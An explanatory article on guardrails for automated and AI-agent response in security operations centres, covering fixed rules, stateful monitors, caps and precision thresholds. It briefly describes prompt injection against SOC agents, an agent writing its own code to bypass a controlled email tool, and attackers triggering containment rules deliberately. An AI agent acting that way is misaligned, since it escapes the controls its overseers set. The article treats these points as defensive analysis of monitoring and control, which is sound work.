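# Guardrails for autonomous response in enterprise security

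## Security operations and automated response

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. For a long time, a person on that team decided when to disconnect a computer from the network or lock someone out of an account, but security software now takes some of these steps itself. In autonomous response, software chooses and carries out an action against a suspected attack without a person approving that particular action. This allows a fast response at any hour. However, disconnecting a server stops the business that runs on it, and the software can disconnect a healthy server by mistake. Organisations therefore set guardrails, which are technical or organisational limits on what an automated system may do, when, and on whose authority.

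SOCs vary in size and structure. According to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit MITRE, a small business may give the work to staff who have other duties, a larger organisation usually puts it under one authority, and organisations of any size may buy it as a service. A hired team can act directly on its customer's machines. Microsoft's *Understanding managed response* describes a service in which the company's experts investigate an incident and then isolate machines or quarantine files, on any device the customer has not excluded.

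### From event to incident

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025), the incident guide of the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. Monitoring tools pick out events that might be harmful and alert the security operations center (SOC). An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that breaks security policy or the law.

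Deciding whether an alert is an incident takes judgement. Suppose a clerk's laptop starts connecting to an unfamiliar foreign server at two in the morning. Each connection is an event. A monitoring tool compares the pattern with the laptop's usual behaviour and raises an alert. An analyst then checks the alert against known false alarms and criteria the organisation wrote in advance. The clerk may just be travelling. But if a program that nobody in the company installed is making the connections, the analyst declares an incident and estimates its severity and urgency. Response begins with containment, which means cutting a suspect device, account or address off from other systems to stop an attack spreading. The next step is eradication, which includes deleting the malicious program and closing the attacker's way in. Staff then restore normal service, which is called recovery.

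Software does most of the sorting before analysts look at the data. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) gives figures for the company's hunting team, which covers many customers at once. Each day, the team's systems reduce 7 trillion events to about 14 million leads. From these leads, the team sends customers some 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, roughly one for every 140,000 leads. The ratio shows how little of the raw evidence people could read, but it doesn't measure false alarms, because many leads can belong to a single intrusion.

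Security teams use four kinds of tool to detect and respond to attacks. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) runs on individual laptops and servers, records what programs do there, and can stop them. Security information and event management (SIEM) collects logs from across the organisation and searches them for signs of attack. Extended detection and response (XDR) combines evidence from devices, email, user accounts and cloud services, and can act on all of them. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) carries out prewritten response steps by sending commands to the other tools. Some products combine these functions. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which the Australian Signals Directorate published with American and other partners, notes that some SOAR platforms have a SIEM built in.

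### What the actions do

The list of common responses is short, and every item on it takes something away from somebody.

| Action | What it stops | What a legitimate user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | An attacker controlling the device remotely, copying data out or moving on to other machines | Network access: shared files, business applications, usually email. If the device is a server, everyone who relies on it loses the service |
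| Disable an account | New sign-ins with a stolen password | Access to everything the account opens. Automated jobs that run under the account fail |
| End a session | Use of a sign-in that the attacker has already hijacked | A few minutes to sign in again, perhaps some unsaved work |
| Block an address | Traffic between the organisation and an attacker's server | Any honest service at the same address, for everyone behind the block |
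| Kill a process | A malicious program that is running now | Unsaved work, or a job such as a backup that stops halfway |
| Quarantine a file | The file opening or running again | A document, or a program that needs the file to work |
| Quarantine a message | A recipient opening a harmful link or attachment | A genuine message, such as an invoice, that never arrives |

Several of these response actions work poorly alone. An attacker who still has the password can sign back in after the SOC ends a session, and a program can restart after the SOC kills its process. The stop-and-quarantine command in Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file* therefore stops the process and quarantines its file in one step.

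The disruption a response action causes depends heavily on its target. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes a product that keeps an isolated computer connected to the security service, so the SOC can still monitor it and later release it. On some systems, the customer can also leave email and chat working. A clerk could tolerate having a laptop isolated this way for a morning. But if the isolated machine is a server running Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting virtual machines, every virtual machine on it loses its network traffic too. The product can also contain a device that does not run Microsoft's security software, by having the protected machines around it block communication with it. If that device is a router through which other computers reach the network, the operator sees a warning that connections may fail but can still proceed.

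Wrongful containment is the containment of a device, account or address that was not compromised. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform, even an ordinary one, may mistake regular behaviour for an incident and isolate the system concerned. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, a workshop paper by Addington from February 2026, describes three hypothetical cases in which an AI system's response causes harm, none of which requires exotic technology. In the first, the system wrongly decides that a Microsoft update server is hostile and blocks it, so the whole company stops receiving security patches. In the second, it sees heavy load on a server during planned maintenance and kills the backup. In the third, it detects a real attack that is sending data out through DNS and blocks DNS, which stops the theft but makes the network unusable.

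### The cost of waiting

Having a person check each action first would limit this disruption, but the check can take longer than an intruder needs to spread. CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they compromised to another on the same network, an interval the industry calls breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells products that respond quickly, so it has an interest in the number, but ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026), from another security company, gives a similar average of 34 minutes for the same year.

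Breakout time matters because containment is easiest before the intruder moves to other machines. Isolating one laptop may end the incident at that stage, but an hour later the SOC may have to isolate dozens of machines. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, reports that the average was 1 hour 58 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2018 report. CrowdStrike used to hold itself to detecting an intrusion in one minute, investigating it in ten and repairing the damage in sixty. A SOC that took the full hour would now finish long after the average intruder had spread.

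The 29-minute figure is for 2025 and probably overstates the time defenders have now, because AI agents have since taken over more of the attacking. In July 2026, Columbus writes, a decoy system belonging to Amazon's cloud business recorded an AI agent completing a full attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. Some thefts involve no breakout. One criminal group in CrowdStrike's hunting data takes over an employee's account and begins stealing data from online applications in under five minutes, without moving to a second machine. CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure but has not settled on a replacement.

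Columbus recounts a case from September 2026 in which attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. The institute's mean time to detect was 19 minutes, but its first response took 19 hours to mount and containment took another nine. Better detection would have saved only minutes, because almost all of the delay came from people gathering, deciding and acting. A SOC with staff on shift should do far better than these volunteers, who had to assemble in person.

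### Scripts, playbooks and agents

Organisations have been handing parts of that work to software for decades. Addington divides the history into three generations, and the useful distinction between them is which decisions each leaves to the software.

Scripts came first, in the 2000s. They are short programs that an administrator writes for one task, in languages such as Python. A script might read a list of hostile addresses and block each one at the firewall. It tests only the conditions its author wrote, so it can't detect that an address also belongs to a supplier unless the author included a check for that.

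Playbooks came next, starting in about 2015 according to Addington. A playbook is a prewritten sequence of response steps that people or software can run, and a SOAR platform is software that runs playbooks. When an alert arrives, the platform might look up the sender of a suspicious email, search for other recipients, quarantine every copy and end the sessions of anyone who clicked. Unlike a simple script, a playbook can use many tools and take different branches depending on what they return. The software chooses which branch to follow, but people write all the branches in advance, and Addington's main complaint is that a playbook fails when an attack doesn't unfold as they expected.

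The third generation, from 2024, consists of agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An agent reads an alert, then repeatedly chooses what to look up, reads the result and forms an explanation, until it proposes an action or carries one out. The agent decides which evidence matters, what it means, what to do about it and which machine or account to act on. It is limited by the tools and permissions that people have given it.

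That gives the model much more discretion and introduces new kinds of error. A model can state falsehoods fluently. Attackers can also manipulate it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in data it reads, such as a log entry. Its behaviour is also harder to predict. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment from the US Congress's audit office, distinguishes deterministic AI, which follows strict rules to produce predictable outputs, from nondeterministic AI, which may give different outputs for identical inputs. Generative models are nondeterministic. An engineer can read a playbook to learn how it will handle a given alert, but can't predict an agent's response this way.

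The succession has been less clean than Addington's dates suggest. In 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate was still advising organisations on how to buy and set up SOAR platforms. Autonomous response also predates language models, since it includes playbooks that isolate a laptop with no one watching and antivirus software that quarantines a file.

### Limits and the people who apply them

Few SOCs would want a person to approve every quarantined file. The harder cases are consequential actions, where a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse, such as disabling an account or isolating a server. The risk depends as much on the target and timing as on the command. Isolating a clerk's laptop interrupts one person's work, while isolating a domain controller, the server that checks who may sign in to a Windows network, can lock out the whole company. GAO lists mandatory human authorisation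 for consequential AI-initiated actions among 16 options for policymakers, which it does not present as recommendations.

Technical guardrails are built into the software and work even when nobody is paying attention. In Addington's design, a separate program inspects every action the agent proposes and blocks any that would isolate or shut down a core asset, meaning a system on which most others depend. It does this regardless of the agent's reasons, because a deceived agent may have very persuasive ones. The protection depends on how accurate the list of core assets is.

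Organisational guardrails determine who may authorise which actions. MITRE's example is the SOC charter, a document signed by senior executives that sets out the team's function, scope and authority. Although it cannot block commands, a charter can establish whether the SOC may take the payroll system offline without asking the finance department, and therefore whether anyone had the right to let software do so.

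People enter the process at three points. The first is before an action, when a person can approve or refuse it. In Addington's design, the checking program sends some proposals to a human instead of allowing or blocking them itself. An action that a person has approved is no longer autonomous response in the strict sense, and waiting for approval brings back the delay described above.

A person can override an automated response while it is under way, for example by releasing a laptop that was wrongly isolated. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated repair network, but recommend that incident handlers always be able to choose and perform containment themselves, either instead of the automatic measures or in addition to them. Correcting a mistaken response this way requires someone to notice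 the mistake while reversing it can still help.

Afterwards, a person can audit what happened. Nelson and colleagues call for tamper-protected records of responders' actions and a final report on the incident, the response and the lessons learned. Addington's software logs each proposal as executed, escalated or blocked, along with the version of the rules then in force. An audit can't undo the disruption a mistaken action has already caused, but it lets a SOC discover that a rule has been isolating the wrong laptops for a month.

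## Why fixed rules are not enough

A fixed rule is a condition and an action written in advance, and it doesn't change with the state of the organisation. Scripts and playbooks consist largely of such rules. These rules can act within seconds, and a careful author can write one that looks safe. Running a published rule is the easiest way to find the problems.

### One rule, four machines

*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, an online template for security teams by a developer who goes by dandye, sets out when software should isolate a computer. It requires a high-confidence alert from the computer's EDR software, such as confirmed ransomware, and more than ten malicious verdicts on the file behind the alert in Google's threat-intelligence service. The template adds a third test, on the addresses the computer has contacted, with "AND/OR", so a programmer would have to guess whether it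 is compulsory.

Suppose first that a clerk opens an attachment containing well-known ransomware on an office laptop. Both main conditions hold, so the software isolates the laptop. This is the right result, because the clerk loses only a morning and the ransomware reaches nothing else.

Suppose the same file runs on the server that hosts the company's order database. The same two conditions hold, so the software isolates the server and the company can't take orders. That may still be the right decision, because ransomware could destroy the database, but neither condition covers the effect of stopping orders.

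On a third machine, an administrator is running a planned Saturday-night upgrade with a remote-control tool that many scanners flag as malicious because attackers also use it. The EDR software raises an alert, and the rule cuts the server off in the middle of the upgrade. The fourth machine was a test server until last month and now runs payroll, but nobody has updated its inventory record.

The template exempts machines on a do-not-isolate list, which it describes as hypothetical, and requires an analyst's approval for machines tagged "Production" or "High Value Asset" in the inventory. These safeguards would protect the database if someone had tagged it. They don't check for planned maintenance, so the upgrade is safe only if the server is tagged and the analyst happens to know about the work. They wouldn't stop the payroll server from being isolated, because the inventory still lists it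 as a test machine.

### What the alert leaves out

An alert describes suspicious activity on a machine, but usually not the work that isolating the machine would interrupt. Vendors have partly addressed this. According to Trend Micro (2025), its playbooks can now check an asset's group, its criticality and any tags the customer has added. So a fixed rule can use context, but only if someone has recorded it in a form the rule can read.

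Goldberg and Engelberg (2026), in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, measured how much context can matter for findings, which are reports from cloud security products that a resource breaks a rule. A finding might report, for example, that a firewall setting admits traffic from any address. Each finding has a severity that depends only on the rule. Across 99,073 findings, each of 599 rules gave the same severity every time it fired.

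The researchers, from Sola Security, had their own AI agent investigate 9,967 findings that two commercial platforms had graded HIGH in eight production environments. For each finding, the agent formed a hypothesis about how an attacker would exploit the fault. It then checked the flagged resource, the resources connected to it and data from other security products before keeping or changing the grade. It changed 75.1% of the grades, lowering 58.5% and raising 16.6%. In the firewall example, the agent lowered the grade to MEDIUM because it found only internal load balancers behind the open setting, and nobody on the internet could reach them.

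Under 62 of 138 rules, the agent lowered the severity of some findings and raised the severity of others, and for 57 of those rules it did both within a single environment. Changing a rule's severity for the whole company would therefore not have fixed the problem.

Goldberg and Engelberg also recovered the agent's investigation records for 7,243 of the re-graded findings to see where the deciding evidence was. In 49.0% of these findings, the verdict depended on evidence beyond the flagged resource (29.8% on connected resources and 19.2% on another product's data). A rule that checked only the flagged resource would have lacked that evidence about half the time.

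The study gives good evidence that the agent's facts were true. The researchers checked many of the deciding facts directly against the live cloud systems and confirmed 99.4% of those that the checks could settle. Counting every unchecked finding as wrong gives a lower bound of 81.8%. The researchers had no record of which weaknesses attackers later exploited, so they couldn't show that the new grades were better. Goldberg and Engelberg argue, plausibly, that this kind of reading is a precondition for autonomous action, but they tested it only on weaknesses, not on attacks in progress, and the agent took no action on any of the findings.

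The study does not show that the job needs an AI agent. Where a live check could in principle read the facts that decided a verdict, the verdict always fit one of six patterns, such as a resource that is attached to nothing or that can't be reached from the internet. An engineer could write several of those patterns as fixed rules, given the same data from all the products. The study didn't compare the agent with such rules, so it is stronger evidence that rules lack data than that a model needs to replace them.

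### Records that go stale

The more data the rules use, the more someone has to keep current. The isolation template suggests reviewing its criteria every quarter, but a server's role can change in an afternoon. File verdicts and other threat intelligence also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate describes tuning as continuous work, since the environment, the software and the threats all keep changing. Its example is an organisation that collects logs from only ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, which manage accounts and sign-ins. Rules based on those logs cannot respond to an attack on the other two.

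A rule can also fail when a label is current but doesn't match the wording in the rule. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, documentation for a toolkit for building AI agents, warns against writing a rule that blocks an action in "production". The rule would miss "prod" and "Production", and it would let through a request with no label. The documentation recommends listing the environments where the action is allowed, so that the system refuses requests with an unknown label.

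The isolation template, by contrast, lets the software isolate any machine that isn't on the list. Letting it isolate only registered office laptops would have protected the payroll server if the server's record had been missing, but not if the record had been wrong. It would also leave every new laptop without automatic containment until someone registered it.

### Attackers who know the rule

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that in security, an opponent is looking for errors and will reuse them. A fixed rule makes this easier because it produces the same result every time, and anyone can read this particular rule online.

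An attacker could avoid isolation by using a file with ten verdicts or fewer, such as one compiled that morning. Many attackers don't need a malicious file, since they can misuse programs that come with Windows. Microsoft describes an attack on the direct-selling company QNET in which the intruder used one of these, mshta.exe, to fetch malicious code. A file-verdict service would presumably rate mshta.exe as clean, so the template's rule would probably not have fired. Microsoft's product, which combines alerts about behaviour, isolated the machine 128 seconds after the first detection.

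An attacker could also trigger the rule on purpose. Someone with a foothold on an important server could run well-known malware there so that the company's own software takes the server offline. This is an inference from the rule's wording, not a documented attack, and the attacker would already need to be able to run programs on the server. But many people who can run programs on a server are not authorized to shut it down, and the rule would in effect let them do so.

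### Permitted steps that add up

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that many violations exist only in a sequence of actions. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email may leak confidential records if it reads them and then emails an outsider, even though each step was permitted. The paper reports no experiments, but this point doesn't require any.

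Automated response has the same problem. Suppose a shop's website runs on six servers that share the traffic. Isolating one server barely affects the site. But if a faulty detection update flags the same harmless file on all six, a rule that checks each isolation separately will allow them all, and the website will go down.

A rule that checks one action at a time can't enforce a cap, such as no more than five isolations an hour. It allows a sequence of actions exactly when it allows each action in it. If six particular isolations are each acceptable alone, the rule allows all six together. To block the sixth, it would have to block that isolation every time, even when it is the first of the day.

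### What a monitor with a memory can enforce

The cap needs a record of what has already happened. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines what such a record makes possible for monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when its next step would break the policy. These monitors can use the program's history but have no information about what it will do later.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. In a safety property, every violation occurs at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. In symbols, if an execution $\sigma$ violates the policy $P$, then

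$$\exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P,$$

where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps and $\tau$ is any continuation.

One of Schneider's examples is a policy that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor that enforces this policy has two states, "no file read" and "file read". In the first state it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state and blocks sends, so its response to the same command depends on whether the program has already read a file.

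The cap on isolations works similarly. The monitor stores only the times of the last five isolations and refuses another if the oldest was less than an hour ago. This is a safety property because a sixth isolation within an hour violates the cap, and no later step can undo that violation.

The software around a rule can keep track of past actions for it. In the Strands Agents toolkit, this software counts how often an agent has successfully used each tool and passes the count to the rule, which might allow email only while the count is below five. But each count covers only one agent in one session. Ten agents that may each isolate five machines could together isolate fifty, so a cap for the whole organisation needs a shared counter and a clock.

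Deadlines are harder to enforce than caps because, as Schneider noted, a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. It can't enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because it has no action to refuse when the deadline passes. A monitor can likewise enforce the hourly cap by refusing actions over the limit, but a promise to release every isolated machine within an hour needs software that can issue the release itself.

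Blocking actions also can't guarantee that the system responds to an attack. A monitor could stay within the cap on isolations by blocking all of them, even as ransomware spread through the company.

Guardrails for AI agents do seem to work better when they take the agent's earlier steps into account. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a policy for each task and checks every tool call against the steps so far. For a refund, the policy can require the agent to read the list of transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear there. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. Under that assumption, the policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, about twice as many as simple lists of allowed tools did. The agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did without the policies,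 though these weren't security-response tasks.

### Actions nobody listed

An agent with flexible tools can combine actions in ways that no playbook covers. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own program to send email, bypassing the email tool that the organisation controls. They add that, as of March 2026, most agents in companies could not run code this freely.

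In the isolation template, the conditions apply to the EDR software's isolate command. An agent could get the same result by adding a firewall rule that drops all traffic to the server or by switching off the server's network port. Neither action uses the isolate command, so the do-not-isolate list wouldn't apply. Schneider described the same problem in 2000, noting that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including those deep in the system.

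A fixed rule can refuse every tool that isn't on a list, as Strands Agents does by default. This works well when each tool does one thing, but badly if the list includes a command line, which can do almost anything. Tiffany and colleagues think fixed policies suit agents with a single purpose but not general assistants, whose proper actions vary with every request. A SOC agent is somewhere in between, because its list of containment actions can be short but its investigations may need broad access.

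### The case for keeping some fixed rules

Some of the harshest criticism of fixed rules comes from companies that sell the alternative. In a brochure for its Antigena product, Darktrace blames pre-programmed tools for "clumsy quarantines" and "brittle actions", and promises that its email product is "set and forget". Microsoft contrasts its product with static playbooks that need manual tuning. It says the product isolates devices only at 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the devices it isolates are compromised, but doesn't explain how it measured this. In Microsoft's timeline of the QNET attack, the AI decided to isolate the device, and the product then ran a playbook to do it.

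There is little independent evidence on either side. In *How Ready is Your Ready?* (2022), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues observed that playbooks were common but that nobody had tested their effectiveness empirically. The failures of logic and data described above show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

Fixed rules also have strengths that a model can't match. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes software outside the model that checks each action against rules. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. An engineer can test such a rule before using it, predict its effect and later establish why it produced a given result. An attacker can feed it false data, as in the planted-malware case, but can't override it with a persuasive prompt. A language model can weigh circumstances that the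 rule's writers didn't anticipate, but it remains open to prompt injection. Díaz and colleagues conclude that neither approach is enough alone. Google also builds agents and has its own interest in the question, but the conclusion is consistent with the weaknesses of both approaches.

### Prohibitions as a floor

Fixed rules should set the prohibitions that apply in all conditions. For example, no software may isolate a domain controller without a person's approval, and no group of agents together may isolate more than five machines in an hour. Other decisions depend on current conditions, such as whether an attack or the administrator's own tool triggered an alert during an upgrade. A model, better data or an analyst can help with those. An ordinary playbook can still handle obvious cases, like the clerk's laptop.

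Fixed prohibitions can serve as a minimum safeguard only if nothing else can override them. In Cedar, the policy language that Strands Agents uses, a rule that forbids an action always overrides a rule that permits it, so a reader can understand each prohibition without studying the other rules. How the system handles a failed check matters just as much. Cedar's basic method skips any rule that returns an error, so it could ignore a prohibition that depends on a broken inventory lookup. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions, instead refuses the action if any relevant part of the check fails.

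That protects against missing data, but not against an incorrect record like the payroll server's. The prohibition relies on the same inventory, so if several such records were out of date, only the hourly cap, which doesn't use the inventory, would limit the damage.

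## Deciding when software may act alone

Prohibitions cover only actions ruled out in advance. For every other action, someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before software may act without human approval. Microsoft's account of the QNET attack is a useful starting point because it gives times to the second.

### Two minutes at QNET

Microsoft lists these steps:

| Time | What happened | Seconds since the previous step |
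|---|---|---|
| 08:30–09:22 | A user opened a malicious file, and the Windows program mshta.exe fetched a second program from the attacker's server | |
| 09:23:20 | The second program ran, and two detection engines raised alerts within the same second | Clock starts |
| 09:25:02 | The product chose to isolate the device | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation playbook started | 14 |
| 09:25:28 | The device was off the network | 12 |

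The decision took four-fifths of the 128 seconds. One engine had flagged suspicious commands, and the other had matched the wider pattern to real attacks. The product combined their alerts, found no sign that the attacker had reached other machines, and chose isolation as the action most likely to stop the attack immediately. If it had asked an analyst at 09:25:02 and waited five minutes for an answer, the total time would have more than tripled.

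The 128 seconds is the product's response time, counted from the first detection. The attacker had longer than that, because the attack started earlier. By the post's timeline, the user opened the file between 80 seconds and 53 minutes before the alerts. In that time the attacker fetched the second program and began preparing to survive a restart. (A later table in the post dates the run of mshta.exe to about 09:23:20, which doesn't quite fit this timeline.)

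Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal credentials. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, and vendors choose which cases to publish. The response took far less than the 29 minutes that the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data needed to reach a second machine, but it would have been far too slow to stop the fastest, who took 27 seconds. The case also involved a workstation, the only kind of device the product isolates automatically.

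### What 99% precision covers

At the product's threshold of 99% precision, one in every 100 isolations cuts off a healthy device. A vendor whose product isolated 10,000 devices a month at exactly this precision would wrongly isolate 100 of them.

Precision does not account for missed attacks, so a detector that acted only once a year, on one unmistakable case of ransomware, would have perfect precision but be almost useless.

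In the product's documentation, Microsoft defines "confidence" as the precision of its detectors on real production data, which is a better measure than a model's own estimate of its certainty. New detectors first run in audit mode, and Microsoft releases them gradually if they meet its quality requirements. To decide which detections were right, it combines machine-learning outputs, evidence from its other products and classification by experts. Microsoft is therefore evaluating its own detectors, partly with similar tools. If a detector misclassifies an administrator's program, the evaluation might repeat the error.

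Overall precision can also be much higher than precision on one type of device. Suppose the software isolates 1,000 devices and 10 of those isolations are mistakes, which is 99% precision. If 2 of the mistakes were among 950 ordinary laptops and the other 8 were among 50 administrators' machines, precision on the administrators' machines was only 84%. A company with many administrators would therefore see lower precision than the overall figure suggests.

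### Why false alarms dominate

Few devices are compromised at any moment, and this makes high precision surprisingly hard to reach. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to the problem. Let $b$ be the share of devices that are compromised (the base rate), $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of healthy devices on which it raises a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

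$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d+(1-b)\,f}.$$

This is also the precision of software that acts on every alarm.

Suppose 100 of a million devices are compromised, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It finds 95 compromised devices but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 healthy ones, so its precision is 95 in 1,095, or about 9%. To reach 99% precision with the same 95 catches, it could raise only about one false alarm across the million devices. That limit would be nearly the same if it caught all 100 compromised devices.

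Axelsson's example was a small computer installation with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even with perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, only about two-thirds of alarms would be genuine. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson expected the person on duty to have stopped caring about alarms by that point.

Products reduce this problem partly by combining evidence. If two detectors each had the rates in the million-device example and their errors were independent, both would flag about 90 compromised devices and one healthy one, for a precision of nearly 99%. But errors are rarely independent. An administrator's remote-control tool may trigger a file scanner and a behaviour monitor for the same reason. If a tenth of the first detector's false alarms also triggered the second, both would flag about 100 healthy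 devices, and precision would fall to 47%.

Precision also changes as attacks become more or less common, even if the detector stays the same. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), an announcement about endpoint security, reports that attacks which trick web users into running a command grew 23-fold between December 2025 and May 2026. If the number of compromised devices in the example grew by as much, the detector's precision would rise from 9% to 69%. It would fall again when the attacks subsided, so a precision figure that a vendor measured during the surge would be outdated.

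### Acting now or asking first

How much precision is enough depends on what a mistake costs and what the attacker can do in the meantime. Four quantities describe the choice for a single alert:

- $p$, the probability that the target is compromised
- $C$, the cost of the disruption if the software contains a healthy target
- $l$, the loss an attacker causes while the software waits for an answer
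- $r$, the cost of the review itself

Assume for now that the reviewer always decides correctly. A compromised target then ends up contained either way, so the disruption of containing it cancels out. Acting at once is a mistake only if the target is healthy, which gives an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Asking always costs $r$, plus $l$ if the attack is real, which gives $r+pl$. Acting now is better when

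$$(1-p)\,C < r+p\,l, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{C-r}{C+l}.$$

Some invented values show how widely this threshold can vary.

| Target | $C$ | $r$ | $l$ | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $500 | $50 | $20,000 | 2% |
| Order database | $200,000 | $50 | $50,000 | 80% |
| Order database, review twice as fast | $200,000 | $50 | $25,000 | 89% |

For the laptop, even the detector with 9% precision is good enough to act on without review. Isolating all 1,095 machines it flags would waste about $500,000 on healthy ones, while reviewing them all first would cost nearly $2 million, almost all of it from damage during the wait. This comparison assumes that cutting off a thousand people costs a thousand times as much as cutting off one. It would probably cost more, since they would all call the same help desk, which is one reason to keep a cap on isolations.

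Acting alone on the database requires much stronger evidence. If stopping orders cost $10 million instead of $200,000, the threshold would be 99.5%, and the software should ask a person even at Microsoft's 99%. When an action costs less than the review would, as may be true of quarantining one unimportant file, the threshold falls below zero and the software should always act.

If damage grows in proportion to the wait, as the last row of the table assumes, halving the wait raises the threshold from 80% to 89%. Quicker review therefore leaves fewer cases in which software should act alone. At night the wait is longer, so the threshold falls. For the same database, a wait ten times the original would lower it to about 29%.

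*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) sets a threshold equal to the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack. The formula above has the same form when the review cost is zero. If a missed attack is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the paper's threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. This threshold is for showing an alert to a person, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of attention. Using it to decide when to isolate servers would apply the wrong costs.

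Software can also wait for more evidence without asking anyone. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an earlier study of the base-rate problem, notes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes policies based on a waiting time. Waiting makes sense when the next few minutes are likely to show whether a threat is real, as when a second suspicious program would confirm the first, but less so when ransomware is already encrypting files.

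### Reviewers who make mistakes

Human reviewers make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate incidents, gives a human baseline from SOC operations. Experienced analysts working under time pressure with incomplete information recognise about 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms.

The formula can take this into account. Let $d$ now be the share of real attacks the reviewer recognises, $s$ the share of false alarms the reviewer dismisses, and $M$ the loss when the reviewer dismisses a real attack. Acting now is better when

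$$p>\frac{sC-r}{sC+d\,l+(1-d)\,M}.$$

With the midpoint of each range from *SIR-Bench* and an invented cost of $1 million for dismissing a real attack ($M$), the threshold for the order database falls from 80% to about 47%. It falls because waiting for review is less worthwhile when the reviewer sometimes dismisses real attacks and sometimes approves isolating a healthy server. The result depends heavily on $M$. If $M$ were only $50,000, the threshold would be 75%.

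An analyst asked to approve isolating an order database would presumably take more care than one clearing a queue of ordinary alerts, so the baseline may be too pessimistic here. Still, anyone arguing for human approval has to count the reviewer's errors as well as the software's.

### The two policies in a simulation

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared automatic action with human review in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A language model judged alerts from 73 attacks over two days. Under the first policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the second, the software isolated the target at once if the model called the alert malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed the alert if the model called it benign, and sent the rest to a person.

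Human review contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and required 76 reviews a day. The automatic policy took a median of 8.9 minutes and required only 6 reviews a day, but it contained 17 attacks because the model had closed alerts about real attacks. It took 16 actions a day, 2 of which affected harmless activity, such as an engineer dealing with an incident.

Two mistakes in 16 is a precision of about 88%, well short of 99%. When Canale required 95% confidence instead, the software acted 14 times a day with 1.3 mistakes, which is still a precision of only about 91%.

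These are small numbers from an artificial company, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to a real one. But the simulation does show that the formula leaves out closing an alert, which is also a decision the software makes alone, and one that nobody complains about at the time. An organisation could let software isolate laptops but forbid it to dismiss alerts, and these results suggest that isolating laptops might be the safer of the two to automate.

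### Confidence that is not a probability

The formula requires a probability, but security tools often produce scores that only look like probabilities. In a well-calibrated system, for example, about 90% of the alerts scored at 90% turn out to be real. Badly calibrated scores can still help an analyst prioritize alerts, but they can't be reliably compared with a threshold of 80%.

Canale measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of an attack and the outcome (1 for a real attack, 0 for a false alarm). Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. One method of combining signals scored 0.10. Another ranked alerts well but scored 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%.

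Language models' confidence scores can be worse. The small models that Canale trained to judge alerts gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so a confidence threshold would either let all their verdicts through or block them all.

Calibration also decays over time. In a test on real malicious and harmless programs, Canale set a classifier's threshold to give false alarms on 0.1% of harmless programs. In two later months the false-alarm rate was 0.35% and 0.62%, though the classifier still ranked malicious programs above harmless ones almost perfectly. In the million-device example, a rise from 0.1% to 0.62% would cut precision from 9% to 1.5%. Monthly retraining kept the rate near its target in most months.

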